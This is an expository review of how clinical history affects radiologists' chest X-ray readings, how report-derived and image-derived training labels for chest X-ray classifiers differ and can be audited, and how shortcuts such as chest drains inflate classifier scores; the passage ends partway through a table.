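In an experiment published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 1990, Good and colleagues had four radiologists read 247 chest films with and without the history. The study found almost no significant difference for interstitial disease (disease of the lung's supporting tissue), nodules or pneumothorax. Castillo and colleagues describe a paper by Cooperstein and colleagues from the same year, in which five readers also read 247 films and a panel of 20 radiologists set the reference standard. It found no significant difference either, and reading with the history took 6.5 seconds longer on average. The two papers share some authors and used the same number of films, so they should probably not count as independent evidence.

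The result is less surprising given that a film can show all three conditions directly, which should make a history matter less. Castillo and colleagues also note that the histories in Cooperstein's experiment followed general criteria that would suit any examination. A history such as "shortness of breath" gives a radiologist little reason to look harder at any particular part of the film.

*Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* (Test, Shah and colleagues, 2013) examined suspected pneumonia, where a larger effect would be expected. Six radiologists from two children's hospitals read films of 100 children, plus ten duplicates to check consistency. Half the films had originally been reported as raising no suspicion of pneumonia, and the other half as showing an infiltrate in the air sacs (alveolar) or the supporting tissue (interstitial). The radiologists read all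 110 films without the history, then again six months later with the child's age, sex, symptoms and examination findings.

The history made little difference to how well the radiologists agreed with each other. Kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.53 for air bronchograms but did not change significantly for interstitial infiltrates, pleural effusions, or alveolar infiltrates, the sign that most suggests bacterial pneumonia.

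However, individual radiologists each changed their answer about an alveolar infiltrate on an average of 10 of the 100 films, with a range of 6 to 19. Three radiologists tended to report more infiltrates with the history, and two tended to report fewer. One film was of a three-year-old boy with a cough, difficulty breathing and crackles at the base of the left lung. Given this history, four radiologists switched from no infiltrate to infiltrate, and one switched the other way. Test and colleagues suggest that some radiologists use the history to support a possible finding, while others use it to challenge one.

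Test and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy, because confirming pneumonia would have required an invasive test such as a lung biopsy. It is therefore unclear whether the changed answers were better or worse. Even the readings without a history had some context, since the questionnaire asked about signs of pneumonia for every child. Test and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the radiologists suspicious from the start and so hidden part of the history's effect.

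### Histories that mislead

Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993), in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, deliberately gave radiologists some wrong histories. They used films of healthy children and of children with bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Some films in each group were clear-cut and some were equivocal. The clear-cut films always came with the correct history, either "bronchiolitis" or "well child", but half of the equivocal films came with the wrong one.

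When a normal film came with a history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more features of the disease and were more confident about it. On equivocal films of children who did have bronchiolitis, the history did not significantly change the number of features they reported. Babcook and colleagues conclude that the history changes how radiologists interpret features and apparently leads them to see some on normal films. According to Castillo and colleagues' table of results, false positives rose and overall performance fell slightly in this experiment. But their text lists it among those that found a significant improvement, which makes the evidence look a little more favourable than it is.

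Littlefair and colleagues, in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, tested whether a history can raise a radiologist's expectation of disease in general. Thirty-three experienced radiologists searched 47 chest films for signs of cancer, not knowing how many were abnormal. Ten of the films contained a nodule. Each radiologist read the set twice, under two of three conditions: told that the patients had had cancer before, told that the patients were applying for a visa, or given no history.

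Among the radiologists who read under both the cancer and the visa conditions, median specificity was 0.54 with the cancer history and 0.70 with the visa history, or about 17 false alarms versus 11 on the 37 normal films. Sensitivity did not change significantly, but with only ten nodules the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. Neither condition differed significantly from having no history, so only one of the three comparisons supports an effect.

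In an earlier experiment that Littlefair and colleagues describe, Reed and colleagues told 22 radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 of the 30 films they were about to read had nodules. The true number was 15. When the radiologists expected more nodules, they spent longer on each film and fixed their eyes on more points, but their diagnostic performance hardly changed. Together, the two experiments suggest that expecting more disease can make radiologists search harder and report more, without necessarily making them better at telling abnormal films from normal ones.

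### Why the results conflict

Whether the history helps can depend largely on the design of the experiment. In Doubilet and Herman's experiment, the suggestive history pointed to an abnormality that was present, so a reader who trusted it was bound to do well. Littlefair and colleagues attached different histories to the same films, so the history carried no information about which patients had nodules and could only change a reader's threshold for reporting one.

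A patient with previous cancer is more likely than a visa applicant to have a new tumour, so radiologists can be right to use a lower threshold for reporting a nodule in that patient. The extra false alarms in Littlefair's experiment show that radiologists respond to the history, but not that this would be a mistake in a hospital, where the history is usually true.

The reviews fit this explanation. In *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, Loy and Irwig (2004) reviewed 16 articles that compared the same readers with and without clinical information. Accuracy improved overall, but by less in the ten articles that used real histories than in the six that used histories constructed by the researchers. The information did not significantly reduce accuracy in any article. Yapp and colleagues later reviewed 22 studies, as reported in Health Imaging's *What impact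 do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* Performance improved in 15 studies, did not change significantly in six and fell in one.

These counts are good evidence that history helps more often than it harms, but a poor measure of how much it helps with chest films, because the reviews also cover scans and broken bones. Many of the experiments are also old and small. The median quality score in Castillo and colleagues' review was 4 on a nine-point scale.

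*Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (2025) reports a clearer gain for a chest disease. Three expert readers reread the films of 75 children, this time with limited clinical information. Sensitivity for tuberculosis rose from 38.9% to 50.0% and specificity from 87.9% to 97.0%. A shift in threshold would have raised one and lowered the other, so the history must have added information.

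Results differed among the three readers. Two found many more cases with the history: their sensitivity rose from 33% to 57% and from 26% to 43%. The third found slightly fewer, 50% instead of 57%, but this reader's specificity rose from 76% to 94%. The experiment doesn't show whether the history helped the readers see more on the film or gave them separate evidence for the diagnosis. Doctors often diagnose tuberculosis in children partly from their symptoms and their contact with infected people. If the reference diagnosis used the same facts that the readers received, some of the improvement came from that overlap.

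Higher agreement between readers doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy. In *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* (2025), a study of the joints between the spine and the pelvis, agreement between readers (kappa) rose from 0.534 to 0.774 for the right joint and from 0.609 to 0.855 for the left once they had clinical information. But that information included the patient's diagnosis of spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of these joints. Two people who start from the same diagnosis will tend to agree whether or not it helps them read the film.

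### The largest dataset

The largest body of evidence is *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103,592 spoken readings of 50,312 chest films. The 501 readers came from 71 countries; 222 were fully qualified radiologists and the rest were still training as residents or fellows. They explained their reasoning aloud while tracing the cursor over the parts of the film they were looking at.

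About 82% of the films had some clinical context on record, and readers mentioned it in 55% of their readings of those films. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the original radiologist's report. Accuracy was 29.4% for readings that cited context and 24.9% for those that didn't.

That comparison mixes different films, and films with an informative history may be easier or harder to read than others. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at 25,666 films for which at least one reader had cited context and at least one had not. On the same film, readings that cited context agreed better with the report, but by only 1.4 points on average. Their agreement was better on 29% of the films, worse on 27% and the same on 44%.

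The results by condition are almost the reverse of what one would expect from Bayes' rule. For each condition, the table shows the change in agreement with the report when readers cited context (without the same-film correction) and the kappa between readers.

| Condition | Change with context, percentage points | Kappa between readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | +16.0 | 0.92 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | +5.9 | 0.89 |
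| Lung opacity | +3.9 | 0.44 |
| Pleural effusion | −0.8 | 0.90 |
| Oedema | not significant | 0.71 |
| Consolidation | not significant | 0.61 |
| Pneumonia | not significant | 0.30 |

The gain is by far the largest for pneumothorax, which a film can often show directly, and there is no significant gain for pneumonia. Sharma and colleagues point out that the indication for a film often names or strongly implies a pneumothorax, for instance when a patient becomes breathless after a procedure. Such a history could improve detection by prompting the reader to look for the thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, but it could equally let the reader give the expected answer without finding the line.

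Two weaknesses in the design make it hard to choose between these explanations. Sharma and colleagues didn't randomly assign readers to have the history or go without it. They compared readers who chose to mention the context with readers who didn't, and those who did may have been more careful. Comparing readings of the same film controls for differences between films, but not between readers. Some readers may also have used the history without mentioning it, which would make the measured effect too small.

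The other weakness is that "accuracy" means agreement with the original report, and the radiologist who wrote that report usually knew the clinical context. If the request mentioned heart failure, both that radiologist and a later reader might report an enlarged heart, and their agreement would count as a success even if both were wrong. A correct description from a reader who ignored the history could count as an error.

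The readers could also open the original report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes. Since the context was recorded in that report, anyone who looked it up there could also see the expected answer. The low overall agreement suggests that few readers copied the report, but even a small amount of copying could produce a gap of 1.4 points. The CheXthought figures usefully describe how radiologists talk about context, but they are weak evidence that context makes a reading more correct.

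### Reading the film blind first

Many radiologists prefer to look at the film before they read the history. Small (2021) supports this order in *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs*, arguing that a history can narrow the search and that readers are more accurate when they can search the film freely. In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, Karargyris and colleagues (2021) withheld the reason for the examination from the radiologist who read their 1,083 films, because it might have influenced what the radiologist looked for and described.

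Researchers who studied mammograms also advised radiologists to form a preliminary conclusion before reading the history, according to the University of Washington's *Interpreting mammograms* (1996). They thought this might reduce the extra tests that an alarming history can lead to in women who don't have cancer. They still wanted the history to be available, since knowing about a lump or other symptom can help the radiologist choose additional views.

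Blind reading also helps the treating doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a fever and cough raise the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 30%, and an opacity on the film raises it to 63%. If the radiologist has already allowed for the fever and cough in writing "probable pneumonia", and the doctor then counts them again, the estimate rises to 93%. A first impression recorded without the history would let the doctor see how much of the conclusion came from the film.

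The main evidence against reading the film before the history is a 1994 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues, summarised by Castillo and colleagues. Nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal films of children under three conditions. The accuracy score was 0.675 without a history, 0.693 when the history came after they had viewed the film, and 0.745 when it came before. Getting the history afterwards gave about a quarter of the benefit of getting it first, and that smaller gain was not statistically significant. Apparently, readers who had already examined a film did not make full use of the history when it gave them a reason to look at part of the film again.

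Chilcote gives another reason to doubt that an unprompted search is thorough. Studies of eye movements found that few radiologists search in an orderly pattern and that all of them leave parts of the film unexamined. More orderly searches were associated with more missed abnormalities. A first look without the history may therefore avoid the bias it can introduce but miss an abnormality it would have helped to find.

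Berbaum's result is strong evidence against reading the history only as an afterthought. It is weaker evidence against recording a blind impression, reading the history and then searching the film again, because the summary of the experiment does not mention a deliberate second search. The better order probably also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A radiologist looking for a small pneumothorax after a procedure has good reason to read the request first, whereas one reading routine films of healthy people has more reason to worry about false alarms.

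An image-only classifier never receives the history, but the argument that a history helps radiologists by showing them where to look doesn't directly apply to it. The classifier processes the whole film whether or not the request mentions crackles at the left base. It can still miss a faint opacity for other reasons, such as poor training or reduced image resolution.

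## What the training labels record

The patient's history can affect even an image-only classifier through its training labels. Most large datasets use report-derived labels, which a program extracts from the radiologist's report. That radiologist usually knew why the doctor had ordered the film and could look at earlier ones. Image-derived labels come from radiologists who see the image without the report or the history. They are much scarcer because producing them takes radiologists' time.

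The two kinds of label disagree often enough that a developer should audit the labels before trusting a model trained on them. The audit should establish how a sentence in a radiology report became a 1 or a 0, then check a sample of the labels against the X-rays.

### From a sentence to a number

MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 chest X-rays of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2019) includes one of the accompanying radiology reports. It describes opacities at the bases of both lungs that could be due to atelectasis, "but superimposed infection cannot be excluded". The radiologist has not decided whether the patient has pneumonia, and the three main public datasets treat this kind of sentence differently.

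*ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) describes the method used to label ChestX-ray14. Two programs search the findings and impression sections of each radiology report for names of diseases, and handwritten rules then delete every mention that is negated or uncertain. The rules follow the grammar of the sentence, so "clear" in "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" cancels all three conditions. "Cannot exclude" is on the list of uncertain phrases. A film on which the radiologist suspected pneumonia therefore gets the same 0 for pneumonia as a film on which the radiologist ruled it out.

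The rules also produce wrong labels. In one of Wang and colleagues' sample reports, the lungs are "clear without infiltrate or effusion", yet the film is labelled "infiltration". Another film is labelled "pneumonia" although the word doesn't appear in the report, which describes unchanged infiltrates and consolidation. When Wang and colleagues tested the original version on reports that people had already labelled, only 66% of its pneumonia labels were correct, though just 40 of those reports had pneumonia.

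CheXpert is both a dataset of 224,316 films from Stanford Hospital and the program that labelled them. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) designed the program to preserve uncertainty. It searches each report's impression for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, and classifies each mention of a condition as positive, negative or uncertain. It checks for uncertain wording before negation, because otherwise "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would match a rule for "exclude" and count as negative. The condition's label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if every mention is negative. If the impression does not mention the condition, the label is blank.

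For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues ran the CheXpert program and a similar one, NegBio. They used the impression where there was one, the findings section in another 12% of reports, and the last section in the remaining 5%. The sentence about infection is labeled "uncertain" for pneumonia. The table shows how the rules are meant to label four typical statements.

| Statement in the report | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR | Number that developers use for CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR |
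|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia is present | 1 | Positive | 1 |
| Pneumonia cannot be excluded | 0 | Uncertain | 0, 1 or left out |
| No evidence of pneumonia | 0 | Negative | 0 |
| No mention of pneumonia | 0 | Blank | Usually 0 |

The choice in the second row matters for pneumonia. Of the 187,641 studies in CheXpert's training set, 4,576 have a positive pneumonia label and 15,658 have an uncertain one. If the developer changes the uncertain labels to 0, 2.4% of the studies are labeled positive. If the developer changes them to 1, 10.8% are, and the radiologist was unsure about more than three quarters of those.

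Irvin and colleagues trained models with "uncertain" labels counted either as 1 or as 0, and tested them on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled from the images. For atelectasis, counting "uncertain" as 1 gave an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.811 for counting it as 0. For consolidation, counting it as 0 scored higher (0.932 against 0.899), but the difference was not statistically significant. A likely reason for the opposite results is the common phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain. The radiologists labelling these films often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. Pneumonia was not among the five conditions tested, so the experiment doesn't show which rule works best for it.

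The programs are also much better at finding the word "pneumonia" than at recognising when the radiologist is unsure of the diagnosis. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand. The CheXpert program's F1 was 0.956 for finding mentions of pneumonia but only 0.473 for identifying the uncertain ones, compared with 0.817 for uncertain mentions in Stanford's own reports. The programs can also miss negation. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) show the report of a feverish patient with lymphoma that was labelled as pneumonia even though its impression reads "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

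### How the history gets into the label

In an invented example, 100 films show the same faint opacity at the base of one lung. Forty of the patients have a fever, and radiologists write "pneumonia" in 32 of their reports. The other 60 have no fever, and radiologists write "pneumonia" in 6 of their reports. A program that extracts the labels perfectly will label 38 films positive and 62 negative. Since the films look alike, a well-trained image-only classifier gives each one a 38% probability of pneumonia.

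Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, notes that a label of pneumonia or consolidation may be more likely if the patient has a fever. When fever explains most of the difference between positive and negative labels, an image-only classifier cannot distinguish that difference from random error in training, because it has no access to the patient's temperature. Oakden-Rayner suggests that labels from a blind review of the images may be more useful for training, because a model can only learn from what is in the image.

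That argument is a good one if the model is meant to report findings. If it is meant to estimate the probability of a disease, the history improves the label, because a radiologist who takes the fever into account will be right more often. A panel that saw only the images would probably give all 100 films the same label, so the labels would be consistent, but many would be wrong about who was ill.

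When a test set's labels come from radiology reports, some of the classifier's answers will be scored as errors only because the classifier did not have the patient's history, whichever kind of label it was trained on.

### The same 500 studies, labelled twice

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of label on the 500 studies of the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists had labelled each study from the images, without the report or the patient's records, and their majority vote was the image-derived label. Another radiologist had read only the impression section of each report and marked each condition as positive, negative, uncertain or blank. Because a person extracted these labels, the comparison is free of errors by a labelling program.

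Jain and colleagues counted blank labels as negative. They calculated an upper figure for agreement by assuming that every uncertain label matched the image-derived label, and a lower figure by assuming that none did. Average kappa was between 0.31 and 0.43 over the eight conditions with at least 50 positive studies. Pneumonia had too few positive studies to be included.

| Condition | Kappa, lower to upper | Positive on image, negative in report | Negative on image, positive in report |
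|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 0.74 | 53 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.51 to 0.61 | 11 | 65 |
| Oedema | 0.34 to 0.49 | 26 | 49 |
| Lung opacity | 0.40 to 0.41 | 100 | 50 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.29 to 0.34 | 101 | 15 |
| No finding | 0.29 | 38 | 40 |
| Atelectasis | −0.01 to 0.46 | 75 | 31 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | −0.05 to 0.10 | 223 | 5 |

For comparison, two radiologists who labelled the same 900 ChestX-ray14 reports had a kappa of 0.84, according to *TieNet* (2018). They had first practised together on 30 reports, and the dataset was different, but the figure suggests radiologists can usually agree on what a report means. The larger problem is that reports and images contain different information.

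A radiologist with access to the images, reports and both sets of labels then looked for reasons for the disagreements. Some came from clinical context. One impression begins "decreased pulmonary edema", so the report-derived label for oedema is positive. The radiologist who wrote it was comparing the film with an earlier one, but the five who saw only the new film did not find enough oedema to report. Phrases such as "trace residual" led to the same kind of disagreement over pleural effusion, which helps to explain why the report label was positive and the image label negative in 65 of its 76 disagreements.

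Context can also lead radiologists to leave out a finding. In another study, the panel saw an enlarged heart on an intensive care film, but the impression mentions only an opacity at the base of the left lung. Patients in intensive care have repeated films, and radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. The cardiomegaly label is then 0, even though the film clearly shows the enlarged heart.

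Other disagreements came from the labelling instructions rather than from missing context. The radiologist reading the reports followed instructions to mark only the most specific condition. A report of oedema therefore left the broader label "lung opacity" blank, and a report of cardiomegaly left "enlarged cardiomediastinum" (a widening of the heart and the structures around it) blank. The image readers marked every condition they saw. Jain and colleagues think this label hierarchy explains the 223 studies in which the panel saw an enlarged cardiomediastinum and the report reader marked none.

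Reading only the impression caused errors too. In one case the findings section mentions cardiomegaly but the impression does not, so cardiomegaly is labeled 0. Some of the remaining cases were borderline, such as a "possible small right pleural effusion", and in at least one the original radiologist had missed an effusion.

Jain and colleagues don't count how many disagreements each cause produced, so the kappa of 0.31 to 0.43 doesn't measure the effect of the history. Leaving out the two broad labels that the hierarchy affects most gives a rough idea of its importance. The average kappa for the other six conditions is higher but still low, at 0.36 to 0.49, so the hierarchy was only part of the problem.

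They also trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict from a report's impression the labels a radiologist would assign from the image. There were too few image-derived labels for training, so they used an image classifier's outputs instead. VisualCheXbert's average F1 against the panel was 0.68, compared with 0.47 to 0.56 for the radiologist who read the reports. Most of the improvement came from conditions like enlarged cardiomediastinum, where F1 rose from at most 0.21 to 0.73. F1 did not clearly improve for oedema or effusion. The difference is probably because the hierarchy follows a fixed rule that a program can learn to reverse, whereas the words "decreased oedema" don't indicate whether enough oedema is left to see.

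### Findings that reports leave out

In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), Olatunji, Yao and colleagues had one group of radiologists label the images from 1,000 studies and another group label the reports. The image group marked an enlarged heart in 121 studies and the report group in only 37. About 13 studies were in both sets. Devices and other foreign objects were on 186 images but in only 81 reports. Most disagreements arose because the reporting radiologist had left out findings that would not affect care, such as old devices and changes due to age.

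Consolidation, by contrast, was recorded more often in the reports (257 cases) than on the images (143). This may be because a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever has more reason to mention a doubtful opacity, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

The effect of omissions on a classifier depends on whether they are random. Let F mean that the finding is visible and L that the label is positive. Suppose that reports omit a share a of the visible findings and mention the finding in a share b of the films that don't show it. If these errors are unrelated to anything else in the image, then

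P(L | X) = b + (1 − a − b) × P(F | X)

For enlarged hearts, Olatunji and colleagues' figures give an a of about 0.89 and a b of about 0.03. A perfectly trained classifier would then give an unmistakably enlarged heart a probability of only 11%. But as long as a and b add up to less than 1, a higher P(F | X) still means a higher output, so the ranking of the films and the AUROC against image-derived labels would not change.

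Irvin and colleagues' results fit this. On four of the five conditions they tested, all except atelectasis, the model trained on report-derived labels agreed with the image panel at least as well as the labels did. Averaging over many films can remove random errors but not the intensive care omissions, because those are concentrated in films of a recognisable kind. A classifier trained on these films can learn that an enlarged heart on such a film is usually labelled 0, and it will then rank these patients too low.

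In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026) had radiologists re-examine 2,160 MIMIC-CXR studies with the reports available. The radiologists found cardiomegaly in 1,080 studies, but only 14 of those had a positive label in the dataset. Among the other 1,066, the report explicitly denied cardiomegaly in 55 and didn't mention it in the remaining 95%.

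The rate of 14 in 1,080 can't be typical of the whole dataset. Of the audited studies, 1,998 (93%) had the label "no finding", compared with 33% in MIMIC-CXR overall. In the full dataset, 17% of studies have a positive label for cardiomegaly. The audit also excluded portable films and patients who went to intensive care. The audit is good evidence that an enlarged heart can be present under the label "no finding", but it is not good evidence of how often this happens.

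### Labels that overlap

ChestX-ray14 has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation, infiltration and atelectasis, all of which can describe the same white area. Oakden-Rayner thought it was rarely possible to tell the first three apart without clinical information, and found no pattern in which of these labels a film had. The label may depend mainly on the word the radiologist happened to choose. According to Wang and colleagues' counts, 1,046 of the 1,353 films labelled pneumonia have at least one other label.

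Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked 50 films for each label in the dataset, applying two rules because the labels were so ambiguous. The permissive rule accepted a label if the film could plausibly show the condition, and the clinical rule was closer to what a radiologist would report. The table compares the results with the share of labels that Wang and colleagues found correct when they checked their method against reports from another collection.

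| Label | Correct according to reports | Correct on the image, permissive rule | Correct on the image, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Consolidation | not tested | 80% | 66% |
| Cardiomegaly | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Infiltration | 74% | 66% | 36% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |

For atelectasis, the text-mining rules matched the reports almost perfectly, but only half of the labels were correct when checked against the image under the clinical rule. The emphysema labels failed because in 86% of the films the word referred to air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema), not the lung disease. Although 90% of the pneumothorax labels were correct, most of those films showed a chest drain, a problem that the accuracy figure doesn't reveal.

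Rafferty and Rajan repeated the exercise for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 films per dataset, 20 for each of six labels. They agreed with the MIMIC-CXR labels on 52% and 59% of the films and with the CheXpert labels on 49% and 50%. For pneumonia, they agreed with 45% and 40% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and 35% and 15% of the CheXpert labels. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the films, so some of these apparent errors are differences of opinion.

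They then checked the reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the label on 70 films, and the report supported the radiologist on 64 of them. The share was similar in MIMIC-CXR. By this account, most errors arose when the program extracted the label. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the programs had mostly worked and the reports were incomplete.

The difference probably comes from how they chose the films. Five of Rafferty and Rajan's six groups contained only films labeled positive for some condition. In such a sample, it is easy to find a program's false positives but hard to find conditions that the report never mentioned. Half of the films in the other audit showed an enlarged heart, so that audit was bound to find omissions. An audit of only positive labels can therefore miss the most common error in the dataset.

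### Better labels and the questions they answer

Language models are replacing the older extraction programs and seem to make fewer mistakes. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) compares GPT-5.4's labels with the existing labels of a chest CT dataset. Radiologists reviewed 100 disagreements and judged the language model right in 72 and the old label right in 25. Because they reviewed only disagreements, the sample could not reveal errors that both methods shared. Uncertainty is still difficult to extract from reports. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), a study of arm X-rays, a language model identified only some of the uncertain cases that people had found.

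Some developers check label extraction by measuring agreement between language models. *Med-AR* (2026) ran seven models on 1,000 reports, and acknowledges that agreement measures how reproducible the extraction is and can miss errors the models share. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) gives a similar warning about two labelling programs, one of which was instructed to follow the other's conventions.

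A language model also can't recover what the radiologist left out. The instructions in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) tell the model to output 0 for any finding the report does not mention, the same convention developers used with the older programs. Better extraction would correct many of the errors that Rafferty and Rajan found, but it would do little to reduce the disagreements in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where a radiologist had already done the extraction.

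Some panels of radiologists label the images directly, without using the reports. Steiner and Shetty (2019) describe one such panel at Google in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*. They chose pneumothorax, fractures, nodules or masses, and airspace opacity, partly because they could evaluate models on these findings without clinical data. According to Google Cloud's documentation, three radiologists first read each film independently, knowing only the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray beam. If they disagreed, they reviewed it again with each other's anonymous answers and notes, for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. This produced adjudicated labels for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 films.

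A second Google set has labels for all fourteen ChestX-ray14 conditions, including pneumonia, on 810 films. The radiologists again knew only the patient's age and the view. Because pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, a positive label can only mean that most of them thought the film looked like pneumonia. Using more radiologists would make that judgement more stable, but it wouldn't add clinical information such as whether the patient had a fever.

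A CT scan or the patient's eventual diagnosis can provide a label that doesn't depend on what anyone saw on the film. Johnson and colleagues mention a Japanese collection of 247 films in which a later CT confirmed the nodule labels. Such a label can be positive even if the nodule is invisible on the film, which is appropriate if the question is whether the patient has one. CT labels introduce selection bias, because only patients whose doctors had a reason to order a CT are labeled. A final diagnosis of pneumonia depends on which criteria the doctors used, and it isn't fully independent of the film because they have usually read the X-ray report.

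| Label | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Report-derived | Would a radiologist who knew the history mention this condition in the report? |
| Image-derived, from a panel | Would most radiologists see this finding on this film alone? |
| Confirmed by CT | Is the abnormality present in the chest, whether or not the film shows it? |
| Final clinical diagnosis | Did the patient have the disease, according to the criteria the doctors used? |

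Training on labels from one row and testing on labels from another can be reasonable if the developer does it deliberately. Irvin and colleagues trained on the report-derived labels in the first row and tested on those in the second. Using report-derived labels for both is riskier because, as Oakden-Rayner points out, a model can reproduce the errors in the labels and still score well. This risk applies to CheXNet's original fourteen-label results on ChestX-ray14.

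### How to audit a label

The following procedure combines steps from these audits.

1. Write down the question that the model should answer, and choose the kind of label that can answer it.
2. Find out which section of the report the program used, and count the positive, negative, uncertain and blank labels before anything turns them into 0 or 1.
3. Draw random samples from the positive labels and from the negative ones, and sample uncertain and blank labels separately if the dataset still distinguishes them. Take one film per patient. In ChestX-ray14, 43% of the patients have more than one film, and they account for 84% of the films.
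4. Give at least two radiologists a written rule for what counts as positive, and have them read the films without the label, the report or the history. The rule matters: with Oakden-Rayner's two rules, the share of correct "infiltration" labels was 66% or 36%.
5. For each disagreement, open the full report and any earlier films, and record the cause. A program's mistake calls for better extraction, a hierarchy problem for a change to the coding, and an omission for new labels from the images. If the history caused the disagreement, go back to the question in step 1.
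6. If the model is supposed to predict a disease, also compare a sample of the labels with the final diagnoses.

The samples need to be larger than most published audits have used. If a share p of n labels turns out to be correct, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When 60% of labels are correct, the margin of error is 21 percentage points for 20 films, 14 for 50, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. Rafferty and Rajan used 20 films for each label, which is enough to identify a very bad label but not to rank the labels reliably.

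The negative labels need the larger sample, because even a low error rate among them can mean many missed cases. In an invented dataset of 100,000 films, each from a different patient, 2,000 are labelled positive for some finding. Radiologists check 100 of the positives and confirm 60, which suggests that about 1,200 of the positive labels are correct. They also check 100 of the 98,000 negatives and see the finding on three, which suggests about 2,940 missed cases. By these estimates, the label has caught only 29% of the films that show the finding.

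That 29% is very uncertain. Seeing the finding on three of 100 negatives is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so the label could have caught between 13% and 66% of the cases. If the radiologists check 1,000 negatives and see the finding on 30, the range narrows to between 22% and 38%, leaving aside the smaller uncertainty about the positives. Radiologists who wrongly see the finding on 3% of clear films would also produce about 30 apparent misses, so other radiologists should confirm each one before it is counted as a miss.

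## Testing whether a model detects disease or the patient's circumstances

A classifier can learn the wrong feature even from correct labels. In ChestX-ray14, most films correctly labelled as pneumothorax also show a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air out through the chest wall. A drain is usually much easier to see than the thin edge of a partly collapsed lung, so a network can do well on these films by detecting the drain. The drain is a shortcut because it predicts the label without being a sign of the disease.

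An image-only classifier can infer part of the clinical history it wasn't given from clues in the X-ray, known as shortcuts. A drain shows that a doctor has already treated the patient, and marks from a particular scanner can show which ward the patient was in. To measure how much a model's score depends on such clues, researchers compare patients whose circumstances are alike but whose diagnoses differ. They can also edit the X-ray to remove the disease and leave the clue in place.

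### Chest drains

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a review of the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet revealed the drain problem. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces the model had missed had no drain, then checked every pneumothorax in the test set and found that 80% had one. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain, 0.77 for those without, and 0.87 overall. The overall figure therefore mostly describes patients whose doctors had already found the pneumothorax. A model would be most useful for detecting untreated pneumothoraces, which can be life-threatening.

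Pneumothoraces without a drain might be smaller and harder to see. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether each patient had a drain, including patients without a pneumothorax. Their test set had 3,062 films of patients lying down. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, 75% had a drain, compared with 13% of patients without a pneumothorax. Drains were about equally common with small, medium and large pneumothoraces (75%, 78% and 72%), so size can't explain much of the difference in detection between pneumothoraces with and without a drain.

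A program that detected drains perfectly and ignored the lungs would score an AUROC of about 0.81 on these patients. One of Rueckel and colleagues' prototypes, trained on ChestX-ray14, scored only 0.73. The table shows how the AUROCs of this prototype and their final one changed depending on which patients were compared.

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Patients without | Earlier prototype | Final prototype |
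|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| With a drain | All | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Without a drain | All | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| With a drain | Without a drain | up to 0.86 | up to 0.97 |
| Without a drain | With a drain | no better than chance | better than the earlier prototype above 1 cm |

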